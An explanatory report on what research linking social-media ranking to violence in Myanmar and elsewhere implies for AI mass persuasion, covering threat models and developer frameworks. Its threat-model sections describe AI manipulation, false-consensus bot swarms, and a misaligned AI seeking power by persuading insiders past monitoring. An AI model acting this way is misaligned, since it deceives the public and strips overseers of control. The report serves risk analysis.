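# What research on recommender systems and violence shows about the risk of mass persuasion by AI

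## What is being asked, and what would count as evidence

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) all use one. Investigators, journalists and researchers have accused these systems of helping to cause riots, hate crimes and, in the best-known case, the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar. The head of a United Nations mission said that Facebook had played a "determining role" there (Barrett, Jackson and Hendrix, 2024, *‘We Want You To Be A Proud Boy’*). People who study the risks of AI often cite this history as a warning. They reason that if software that only sorts other people's posts could help to make a population violent, software that writes its own arguments might do it more easily.

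The warning is only as strong as the causal claim it rests on. Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 400 studies and concluded that extremists exploit social media to facilitate political violence, but that the research does not show social media to be the sole or even the primary cause. "Facilitate" does not specify how much social media contributes. It could describe a platform without which an attack would never have happened, or one that only hosted the attacker's last post.

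Suppose a man posts that the refugees living in a local hotel are dangerous. The platform ranks the post near the top of many feeds, eight thousand people see it, and two nights later someone sets fire to the hotel. Whether the ranking was a cause of the fire depends on what would have happened without it. Perhaps the post would have reached six thousand people anyway, because users shared it. Perhaps the arsonist never saw it, or saw it after weeks of planning, or learned nothing from it except the address. Or perhaps he wasn't hostile to refugees until his feed filled up with such posts. The ranking is a cause in only some of these cases, but the sequence of post, audience and attack is the same in all of them, so that sequence alone can't show whether the ranking was a cause.

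### How a feed gets its order

Platforms rank content mostly by predicted engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) defines engagement as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, like, comment or repost, and includes the time spent looking at it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, platforms settled on this target because it gives them feedback on every post. They may care about advertising revenue or about keeping users satisfied for years, but no one can trace either back to a single decision about which post to show next.

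X has published much of its code, so its feed makes a good example. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the 2025 version builds a timeline. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and filters out those that are too old or already seen. For each remaining post, a model predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the user will like it, reply to it or repost it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results into a score, and mixes the highest-scoring posts with advertisements. X (2026) describes the same kind of sum in the notes to its newer code, with negative weights for the chance that the user will block, mute or report.

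The weights matter a great deal. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) give three that X published in 2023: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose the model predicts that a certain user has a 4% chance of replying to a hostile post, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 5% chance of liking it. For a friend's holiday photograph, it predicts a 0.5% chance of a reply, 2% of a repost and 20% of a like.

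- Hostile post: 13.5 × 0.04 + 1.0 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.585
- Photograph: 13.5 × 0.005 + 1.0 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.188

The hostile post scores three times as high, although the user is four times as likely to like the photograph. These three terms treat a furious reply the same as a friendly one. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. With the other two weights unchanged, the hostile post would still score higher, at 0.245 to 0.145. However, the probabilities here are made up, and hostile posts don't necessarily draw replies. In the 2024 election posts that Li and Gao studied, angry or disgusted language was slightly associated with reposts rather than replies.

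Whether ranking favours hostility therefore has to be measured against a baseline. Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that content gets because a recommender system ranks or suggests it, compared with a stated alternative, usually a feed that shows the newest posts first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) made that comparison on Twitter and found that tweets in the ranked timeline expressed more animosity towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how spread out a quantity is, and lets researchers compare effects on different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 SD moves a middle score above about 59% of the others.) A newer study is consistent with this. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*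 (2026) reports that X's feed put engagement first and served users ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger.

People with chronological feeds can still see hostile posts, because resharing can carry a post a long way from one follower to the next without any ranking. The effect of ranking on reach is also hard to predict. In a simulation by the Knight First Amendment Institute, making users 10% less likely to see a post hardly changed how far it spread, while making them 20% less likely shrank its reach tenfold. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that, in several companies' long-running experiments, users with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platform. A ranked feed could therefore expose someone to more hostility just by keeping them there longer.

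A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to write and hold conversations, and a chatbot is an LLM that a company offers for conversation. A recommender system selects from what other people have written, while a chatbot writes the content itself, for one person, and can answer that person's objections. A ranked feed also shows a hostile post to thousands of people who never asked for it. By contrast, *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges in which X users called on Grok, the platform's chatbot, in public threads, and found that most wanted context or to check a claim and that Grok's replies reached few people.

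Social media companies are combining recommender systems with LLMs. Bekavac and Mayer found that X now uses an LLM to label posts for its ranking code, and Meta's chief executive has said that the company is merging LLMs with the systems that power Facebook and Instagram. But an LLM that scores posts does a different job from one that argues with a reader, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

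### Three claims that need different tests

People who blame "the algorithm" for an attack may be making any of three claims.

The access claim is that having social media at all raised violence. Testing it means comparing places or periods with the platform to similar ones without it. The ranking claim is that the recommender system raised violence beyond what the same platform would have produced with a different feed, such as a chronological one. Testing it means comparing people who all have the platform, with only the selection and order of posts differing. The persuasion claim is that violence rose because content changed people's minds. Testing it means checking whether people's minds changed and whether that led to the additional attacks.

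Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Barrett and colleagues describe Hindu nationalists in India using WhatsApp to persecute Muslims. WhatsApp is a messaging app where users forward messages to one another without an engagement-ranked feed, so this harm would support the access claim but not the ranking claim. They also describe Facebook recommending groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret war against a Satanic elite, to users who already followed other conspiracy theories. Such recommendations can bring believers together without converting anyone. The persuasion claim matters most for the fear of mass persuasion by AI, and a study that shows only that violence rose when Facebook arrived does not test it.

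### Four routes from a post to an attack

Persuasion is one of several ways a medium could increase violence. *Online Extremism and Offline Harm*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, discusses coordination, changed preferences (which this report calls persuasion) and changed norms. A medium could also act as a trigger for violence. Each of these four should leave somewhat different evidence.

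| Route | What happens | Pattern that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Content changes what people believe or want, and some of them then act on it | Hostile attitudes grow with exposure, even among people who had none, and last after it ends; some attackers have no history of hostility |
| Coordination | The medium helps people who already hold hostile views to find one another and act together | Planning talk comes before attacks; group attacks rise more than lone ones; the effect is larger where many local users know one another |
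| Trigger | Content makes an existing grievance salient, and so affects when or whether an already hostile person acts | Attacks rise within days of a burst of posts and soon fall back, mostly in places where hostility was already high |
| Norm | Content changes what people think others accept, without changing their own views | People's estimates of what others think shift while their own opinions stay put; attacks follow visible signs of approval |

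The SSRC essay gives an example of this reasoning. Its author and two colleagues matched activity on Parler, a right-wing platform, with nearly 2,000 protests, brawls and other contentious events across the United States in 2020 and early 2021. When a county had more Parler activity in one month, it tended to have more right-wing unrest in the next. But the posts contained very little talk of planning, and the amount did not rise and fall with the unrest. This counts against coordination on Parler itself, though people may well have planned in private messages. The essay also notes that hate crimes rise too soon after hateful tweets for much organising to have taken place.

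It concludes, from work up to 2021, that there is evidence that norms changed but little evidence that preferences did. The speed of the rise fits a trigger just as well as it fits changed norms. To tell these two explanations apart, a researcher would have to ask people what they believed their neighbours would tolerate, because crime records do not contain that information.

### Correlation, chance and accident

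Suppose that districts with more hateful posts also have more attacks. The attacks could be causing the posts, because people post about violence they see in the news. Or something else, such as a terrorist bombing or a bitter election campaign, could cause both in the same week, even if none of the attackers had read a post. Checking which came first helps only a little. In the Parler data, the activity came a month before the unrest, but an approaching election could have driven both.

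Studies that start from the attackers have a different problem. Barrett and colleagues cite a study of 235 convicted terrorists in British prisons, whose records suggest that social media plays a growing part in radicalisation. Testing whether social media made them terrorists would require a matching group of violent extremists who had never seen incendiary posts, which is nearly impossible to assemble. It is also hard to separate the influence of one medium from that of another. When a user's Twitter feed carries a Fox News clip of a politician making a false claim, the influence might come from the platform, the broadcaster or the politician.

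A randomised experiment deals with these problems by assigning people to conditions by chance. If a coin toss decides who gets the chronological feed, the two groups start out alike on average in their anger, their politics and their friends, and any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the feed. In a natural experiment, an outside event, such as an outage or a new law, changes exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If a technical fault takes Facebook down in some towns and attacks fall only there, neither local hatred nor the news cycle explains the fall. The inference fails if the event affects violence in some other way, as when a storm that cuts the internet connection also keeps people at home.

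The two designs have produced different results. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, describe a fairly consistent and worrying pattern in the natural experiments, including more hate crime, while the randomised trials find small or conflicting effects on attitudes. One explanation is that the natural experiments have hidden flaws. Bak-Coleman and colleagues favour another, that randomised trials can miss effects that spread between people. They compare this to a power grid. If an experimenter raises demand at a few randomly chosen substations, the rest of the grid absorbs it and the extra demand looks harmless. If the experimenter raises it at enough of them, the whole grid fails, including the untouched substations, so the two groups again look alike. Similarly, a person given a chronological feed still lives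 among friends who have ranked ones. This argument explains how trials could miss a real effect on a society, but it is not by itself a reason to believe that the effect exists.

### Why no trial measures violence directly

Trials face a simpler obstacle, which is that attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 commits an attack in a given year and that some change to the feed doubles this to 2 in 100,000. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling (the "power" of the trial) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the change does nothing. The usual formula for the number of people in each arm is

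n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of attack, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. The squared bracket is about 7.85. The middle term is almost exactly 3 in 100,000, and the difference between the rates is 1 in 100,000. The answer is about 2.4 million people in each arm, among whom the researcher would expect some 24 attacks in one and 47 in the other.

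A doubling of attacks would be an enormous effect, but with 20,000 people in each arm, the expected count would be only 0.2 attacks in one arm and 0.4 in the other, so the most likely result by far is no attacks in either. Detecting a 50% rise would require about 7.8 million people in each arm, and detecting a 10% rise would require about 165 million.

A large platform has enough users to run an experiment with several million people in each group. Companies have kept some users on chronological feeds for years in experiments, but the results they have shared are about time spent and whether users come back. Counting attacks would require matching each user's account to police records.

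So trials measure attitudes instead, such as how warmly people feel towards an out-group or whether they approve of political violence. Everyone in the sample can answer these questions, so a few thousand people are enough. But the trials don't test whether changes in these attitudes lead to attacks. Average hostility can rise without any change in the few people capable of arson, and a change in those few alone would barely move the average.

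The evidence on violence itself comes mainly from natural experiments, because police and news records cover whole countries, which gives researchers enough attacks to study even though attacks are rare. The records group attacks by town and week, so researchers can seldom tell what an attacker had read. An outage cuts off friends, groups and private messages along with the ranked feed, so it can test the access claim but is a poor test of the other two.

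## How AI persuasion might harm whole populations

A threat model describes the steps by which a technology would lead to a particular harm. People who worry about AI persuasion hold at least seven different threat models, and a finding that refutes one may not affect the others.

Papers on AI persuasion define the term differently. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines it as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended the change. Its example of unintended persuasion is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was checking the company's chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language in 2022 and came to believe that it was sentient. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy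 evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception is the kind of manipulation that instils false beliefs. The paper acknowledges that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite medical evidence and shame the client in the same session. Rational persuasion can also cause harm if the person lacks a fact that would have changed the decision.

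### Converting the peaceful and helping the hostile

The broadest fear is mass conversion, in which optimised messages turn peaceful people hostile. Ideas usually spread slowly, because some people have to be won over before they can win over others. Burtell and Woodside argue that an AI system able to speak directly to millions of people could skip this process and change mass opinion quickly, and that political institutions may be unprepared for such a sudden change. They also argue that a machine might persuade better than a person because it can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will work best, it never tires, and it can adjust its approach using what it has learned from other users. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, also raise the possibility that AI could be used to manipulate beliefs and behaviour across whole populations.

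These writers are mainly worried about democracy and human autonomy. Their argument extends to violence only if the messages also promote hostility and that hostility affects what people do. Burtell and Woodside borrow a distinction from 1950s psychology between an opinion, which is the answer a person usually gives to a question, and an attitude, which is an inclination to approach or avoid someone or something. They consider changes in attitude more dangerous because attitudes are more closely tied to behaviour.

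AI can help people who are already hostile without persuading them of anything. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets one of its thresholds at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so it doesn't count anything an attacker could have found then with an ordinary search engine. OpenAI assumes that some people already want to create these threats and asks whether the model would enable them to. The same reasoning could apply to a man who wants to burn down a hotel but lacks a plan or an accomplice. Facebook's recommendation of QAnon groups to people who already believed conspiracy theories is a precedent for helping him find an accomplice.

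### Long conversations with a few vulnerable people

A chatbot might also radicalise a few vulnerable people without affecting anyone else. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that generative AI poses a new kind of risk because it can adjust its approach to each reply and persuade a person in steps too small to notice over a long exchange, and because no human reviews most of the conversations. Some chatbots hold people's attention for a long time. Burtell and Woodside cite an in-house study of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot first built by Microsoft, in which conversations averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine when people text each other. They add that a machine can keep talking indefinitely to people whom others find exhausting, and so might have more influence over antisocial people than any human.

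El-Sayed and colleagues mention a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. He did not attack anyone else, and a chatbot that can deepen despair may be less able to create hatred.

This threat model concerns a tail effect (a change in the number of people at the extreme) rather than an average effect (a change in the typical person). Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and leads one in ten million of them to carry out an attack they would not otherwise have carried out. That would cause 50 attacks, yet a trial with 5,000 participants would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including any of the attackers.

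### False consensus, defaults and elections

People tend to adopt the views of those around them, and they are bad at estimating what those views are. The false-consensus threat model relies on both tendencies. Burtell and Woodside note that the Chinese government is thought to enlist people to post favourable comments in bulk, and they expect automation to make impersonating large numbers of people far cheaper. In the 2025 draft of *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues describe the automated version as a swarm of AI agents that coordinate without supervision, infiltrate communities and imitate how people behave in groups. The Max Planck Society's summary of the article, *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, names the illusion of widespread agreement as the main danger, because it can shift opinions and norms. A shift in norms could in turn lead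 to violence. A man who reads two hundred approving comments under a report of an arson attack may conclude that his neighbours would tolerate another, even if his own opinion of arson hasn't changed.

AI models can influence people through their defaults, meaning what the models do when the user has not asked for anything in particular, such as which facts they mention first or which side they treat as the reasonable one. This needs no fake accounts and perhaps no plan. Burtell and Woodside argue that if most persuasive power shifts to machines, people's beliefs may come to match the machines' beliefs, and so depend on the few people who run the machines or on whatever the machines have an incentive to promote. They imagine a user who asks a companion chatbot what to have for dinner and is given the name of a restaurant that paid for the mention. The same chatbot could ask what the user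 thought of last night's political debate and then cast doubt on one candidate.

Campaigns and their supporters spent more than $14 billion around the 2020 elections in the United States, according to a figure cited by Burtell and Woodside. Some of the work of persuasion, such as knocking on doors, still needs volunteers. If a commercial AI service could do that work, a campaign might need only money to persuade large audiences. The direct harm would be a changed election result. Violence would require a further step, such as a disputed count or a winner who incites it.

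### An AI that persuades on its own behalf

In the last threat model, a misaligned AI persuades people without any person directing it. Such an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and some researchers expect it to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Burtell and Woodside add persuasion to this older worry. They suggest that if machines became more persuasive than 99% of people, human discussion could gradually degrade across society and people could gradually lose control of their own future.

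A faster version would involve persuading far fewer people. An AI seeking more computing power or less supervision might have to convince only an engineer, a manager or a minister. Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game that players win by negotiating in private, showed a limited form of this skill. It predicted what each player intended, wrote its messages accordingly, and came first in a tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was a machine. But in Diplomacy everyone expects to bargain with rivals, and losing has no serious consequences. Lemoine's case suggests that persuading one insider may also not be enough, because after LaMDA convinced him, his supervisor dismissed his claims and Google put him on leave.

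### The links in each chain

| Threat model | Links that must all hold |
|---|---|
| Mass conversion | Messages reach many people who were not hostile; their attitudes change, towards hostility; the change outlasts the message; opposing messages don't cancel it; some of the converted attack |
| Help for the already hostile | People who want to attack lack a plan, knowledge or allies; an AI system supplies them despite its safeguards; they could not easily have got them elsewhere; an attack follows that would otherwise have failed or never begun |
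| Radicalisation of a few | Vulnerable people talk to a chatbot at length; it feeds hostile beliefs instead of challenging them; no one else draws the person back; the person attacks, and would not have done so without the conversations |
| False consensus | Someone runs many accounts that the platform fails to remove; real users see them and take them for people; those users revise their idea of what others accept; some act on it |
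| Influence through defaults | Much of the population relies on a few models; the models lean the same way on something important; users absorb the lean instead of ignoring it or switching; small changes add up and other sources don't correct them |
| Paid persuasion in elections | Campaigns or states can buy the service; voters who might change their minds pay attention to it; it moves more votes per dollar than existing methods; the effect lasts until polling day; rivals don't cancel it; the margin is small enough to matter |
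| Misaligned AI seeking power | An AI system has unintended goals and seeks power; it persuades people who can grant it; colleagues and monitoring systems fail to stop them; people cannot take the power back |

A long chain of events is less likely than it seems. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of happening given that the earlier ones happen, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But the result depends on how the steps are listed, and someone can make any threat look remote by splitting a single step into three.

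### Recommender systems as a precedent

Burtell and Woodside list recommender systems, along with LaMDA and Cicero, as present-day examples of persuasive AI. They cite accusations that YouTube and Facebook sent users down "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme content because such content drove clicks and engagement. They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 argument that a recommender system, which scores well when it correctly predicts what a user will click, can improve its score either by learning the user's tastes or by making those tastes easier to predict. If people with extreme views click more predictably, a system could raise its score by making its users more extreme, even if nobody intended it to.

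This argument is why people worried about misaligned AI took an interest in social media. In it, software harms people by pursuing a goal slightly different from the one its makers cared about. Burtell and Woodside's evidence for it is a simulation from the University of California, Berkeley, in which a recommender system shifted simulated users' preferences away from where they would have gone on their own. They write that it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

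Contributors to online forums about AI risk have disagreed about how much recommender systems reveal about the dangers of AI. Some argue that these systems already make catastrophe more likely, citing the violence in Myanmar, political polarisation and the decline of democracies since about 2012. Others worry that feeds could shelter irrational ideologies from criticism for so long that the ideologies become permanent. Sceptics reviewed the best-known arguments and found them plausible but supported by little data. They noted that campaigners against engagement ranking cited lynchings linked to WhatsApp, which has no such ranking. They also doubted that studying feeds can reveal much about misaligned AI, because a recommender system doesn't make plans in new situations.

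The sceptics thought that tools built to persuade people would eventually be possible, but distinguished them from feeds that polarise people as a side effect. They doubted that people would build persuasion tools on a large scale, and thought that AI systems that answer propaganda with good counterarguments might well keep up. Their opponents replied that propagandists were already using the technology, and that each political camp would build defences that overlooked its own propaganda.

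### The general case for doubt, and the replies

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a broader sceptical case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), responding to fears that generative AI would increase the amount of misinformation, improve its quality and tailor it to each reader.

More misinformation does not necessarily mean more readers, because attention is scarce. A feed already has far more posts than any user will read. If AI multiplied the supply of hostile posts by ten, a user who reads 100 posts a day would still read 100, and would see a new hostile post only in place of another post. Simon and colleagues argue that demand limits how much misinformation people read. False and hostile material is already abundant, yet most people see little of it, and a small group with strong partisan views or low trust in institutions seeks out most of what gets read. Better quality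 also adds little, because propagandists could already edit photographs and write fluent lies, and their audiences seldom insisted on high production values. There is also, in their judgment, only weak evidence that tailoring political messages to the reader makes them much more persuasive.

Mercier also argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are harder to fool than most of us suppose. They compare a message with what they already believe and discount sources they have no reason to trust. On this view, propaganda mostly succeeds with people who already agreed with it or wanted a justification for something they meant to do anyway.

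Burtell and Woodside are alarmed by AI persuasion, but they also give reasons it might be weaker than they fear. A chatbot has no face or body, which people use to judge whom to trust. It can't speak from experience, so its restaurant review is worth less than that of someone who has eaten there. Many people distrust new technology and the companies that control it. A private conversation with a machine may also lack the pressure to conform that makes a crowd persuasive.

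Critics of this case accept parts of it but deny that it covers everything. Scarce attention limits someone who posts into a crowded feed, but a person who opens a chatbot has already decided to give it their attention. People may also resist unwelcome messages less when the speaker can answer each objection as it comes up, or move in the small steps that El-Sayed and colleagues describe. A sceptic can answer that people choose their chatbots as they choose their newspapers and will leave one that keeps contradicting them, but this is less convincing when the user doesn't notice the chatbot's slant.

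The argument from demand applies to some of the seven threat models more than others. It is strongest against mass conversion, which requires people to absorb hostile content that they never wanted. It is much weaker against help for the already hostile, because they are looking for it. A vulnerable person who returns to the same chatbot every night is also seeking it out. False consensus can work on people whose own views never change, as long as they see the fake accounts, and a misaligned AI may need to persuade only a handful of people. Simon and colleagues were writing about misinformation and its mass audience, so most of these cases fall outside their argument.

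### How developers define the risk

Developers have moved in different directions on persuasion. OpenAI listed it as one of four tracked risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, but removed it in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

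Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be measurable, and there must be a threat model in which the harm is that severe. Older tools must be unable to produce the same outcome, at least at that scale or cost. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement which criteria persuasion failed. The last criterion would exclude most slow influence on opinion, since a society has time to notice it and respond. The framework still covers some persuasion under long-range autonomy, which OpenAI lists as a subject for research. Its definition of long-range autonomy includes successful "social engineering", which means tricking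 people into giving access or information.

Fortune (2025) reported that the update divided safety experts, some of whom praised its clearer categories. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly to the removal of persuasion. He also rejected the policy of defending only against dangers that a company can describe in detail, though he was thinking chiefly of autonomous AI. This second objection also applies to the method of listing links, which can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

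OpenAI returned persuasion to its official risks in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI sets out tiers of capability for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that watching how people use a released model may work better than testing the model beforehand. Another of the four risks, loss of control, covers a model that evades its developer, so an AI that gained power by persuading people could fall under that heading instead.

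OpenAI has not updated the older framework to match the new document. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document, it called the older framework the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised a revision, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the current framework.

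Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets a threshold for manipulation, which Google calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can manipulate people well enough to cause large and consistent changes in what they think and do when they interact with it in specified high-stakes situations. It must also be reasonable to expect these changes to cause severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI, which is the kind of comparison a causal claim needs. Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, because it thinks the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. The threshold covers only misuse by people. For its tests, Google DeepMind (2026) distinguishes efficacy, or whether a model's attempts at manipulation work, from propensity, or how often it makes them.

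### How the European Union defines it

The European AI Act bans some manipulative systems that distort behaviour in a significantly harmful way. *Recital 29*, an explanatory text published by the European Commission, describes techniques that impair people's free choice without their knowledge, or that people cannot resist even when they are aware of them. Ordinary political argument by a chatbot would not obviously fall under the ban.

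The Act also places duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, which are spelled out in a code of practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code defines this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This covers both an electorate and a single minister whom a misaligned AI might need to convince. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways, and the rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

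The code's safety chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also requires companies to report serious incidents. If a company learns or has good reason to suspect that its model was directly or indirectly involved in a person's death, it normally has ten days to send the authorities a first report. That report must describe the chain of events and the model's part in it. A later report must analyse which outputs contributed and what the user had typed.

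## Investigations in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Britain

Since at least 2018, investigators have tried to trace how social media contributed to particular outbreaks of violence. They have interviewed survivors, read leaked company documents and questioned executives, but have seldom been able to see what a platform's software showed to whom. Most have blamed a platform for part of the violence.

### What the UN mission found in Myanmar

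The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, in the west of mainly Buddhist Myanmar. On 25 August 2017 a Rohingya armed group called ARSA attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts there, killing 12 members of the security forces. The army responded within hours. According to the main report of the United Nations fact-finding mission, published in September 2018, soldiers and their helpers killed thousands of people, committed rape on a massive scale and destroyed all or part of at least 392 villages. Nearly 725,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh within a year.

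The mission relied on interviews with victims, satellite images and public statements, many of them from Facebook, where the army and the government released their news. Asia Times counted 289 mentions of Facebook in the mission's 444-page detailed report. Most of them give the source of a speech, photograph or statement by a soldier or official, so the count is a poor guide to how much the mission blamed the company.

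Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the United Nations mission, made the remark about Facebook's "determining role" in an interim account of its work in March 2018, Time reported. The mission's written findings six months later were more cautious, calling the role of social media significant and Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate. In its detailed findings, the mission had no doubt that hate speech, on Facebook and elsewhere, had raised tension and helped to create a climate in which people might be more receptive to calls for violence. But it did not say how far Facebook had increased the violence, and asked for independent research on that question. Facebook had been unable to give it figures on hate speech in Myanmar. Chris Sidoti, one of the mission's three members, later said in an interview for Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that the mission had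 no information about how Facebook's algorithms worked. Without that information, it could not test the ranking claim.

The link between message and attack is closer in some smaller incidents. In 2014, riots broke out in Mandalay after a post falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist woman. In early September 2017, two chain messages spread through Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service. One warned Buddhists that Muslims were preparing major violence for 11 September, and the other gave Muslims the same warning about Buddhists. Local organisations reported that the messages caused widespread fear and at least three violent incidents.

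Some of those attackers might well have stayed home if they had never received the messages. But people passed the messages on themselves, as they did on WhatsApp in India, so the incidents support only the access claim. Local conditions must also have mattered a great deal, since the messages reached the whole country but the known violence occurred in only a few places.

### An army with its own plans

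The campaign of August 2017 was a military operation, and the UN mission concluded that the army had planned it. Weeks before the ARSA attacks, the security forces recruited local men, and the army airlifted soldiers from two light infantry divisions into Rakhine. Only the most senior commanders could order those divisions to move. Soldiers then attacked villages across a wide area in very similar ways, and where civilians joined in, the mission found signs that the army had equipped and directed them. The army had used the same tactics on a smaller scale in October 2016, when some 87,000 Rohingya fled. Its policy of attacking civilians to deprive armed groups of support dates from the 1960s.

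The persecution of the Rohingya is also much older than Facebook. The state had excluded them from citizenship and public life for decades, and officials and nationalist monks described them as illegal immigrants who would outbreed everyone else. The country's news media were covering ARSA in inflammatory terms before the attacks of August 2017.

In 2012, two waves of violence in Rakhine displaced more than 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya. The year before, Myanmar had only 0.02 mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people, compared with 56 in 2016. The UN fact-finding mission noted reports that Facebook posts about the alleged rape and murder of a Buddhist woman added to the tension in 2012, but it also described a hate campaign that used printed publications, speeches, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops. Large-scale violence against the Rohingya evidently did not require most of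 the population to be on Facebook.

Facebook could still have contributed to the events of 2017. Generals may find it easier to expel a minority when the public approves, and some of the civilians who took part may have acted on what they had read. Victoire Rio, a researcher who worked with technology groups in Myanmar, accepts that it is difficult to tie the events to individual posts, but argues that years of Facebook campaigns by the army and nationalist monks prepared the way for them. She points to the overwhelming public support for the army at the time. However, people were also hearing these ideas from politicians, teachers and religious leaders, and the public's support does not show that the army would have held back without it.

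### Facebook's admission

On 5 November 2018, Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence" (Warofka, 2018, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*). The company admitted failing to prevent misuse, but not that its feed promoted hateful posts or that better moderation would have saved a given number of lives.

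The admission accompanied a study that Facebook had commissioned from BSR, a non-profit consultancy. BSR kept editorial control and interviewed 60 people in Myanmar as well as Facebook employees. Its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) reports that posts had been linked to offline violence but that the relationship was "not fully understood". One interviewee blamed the country's circumstances rather than Facebook. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticised the study for avoiding the difficult questions raised by the UN mission, and later critics objected that the study ignored the ranking software.

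The evidence of weak moderation is much firmer. In mid-2014, Facebook employees told activists that the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin. By early 2015 it had two, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which adds that Facebook's translation tool often misread Burmese posts because many users typed in a local encoding it could not handle. The UN mission made four reports about a post that called a human rights defender a traitor and drew comments demanding his death. Facebook replied each time that the post broke no rules. It removed the post weeks later, only after the mission went through a contact at the company.

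By November 2018 Facebook had 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages. It said its own systems had found 63% of the hate speech it acted on there that summer, up from 13% in late 2017. These percentages cover only posts that Facebook acted on, so they can rise even if it misses most hate speech. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*, which covers August 2025 to July 2026, found that hate speech persisted and that the Rohingya were still the most frequent target, although Facebook deleted over half of the serious cases identified.

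### Amnesty's case against the algorithm

Amnesty International, which campaigns for the Rohingya to receive compensation, made a stronger accusation in 2022. It argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted incitement against the Rohingya, and that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had "substantially contributed" to the atrocities. Amnesty interviewed refugees, activists and aid workers. It also used the Facebook Papers, internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed in 2021.

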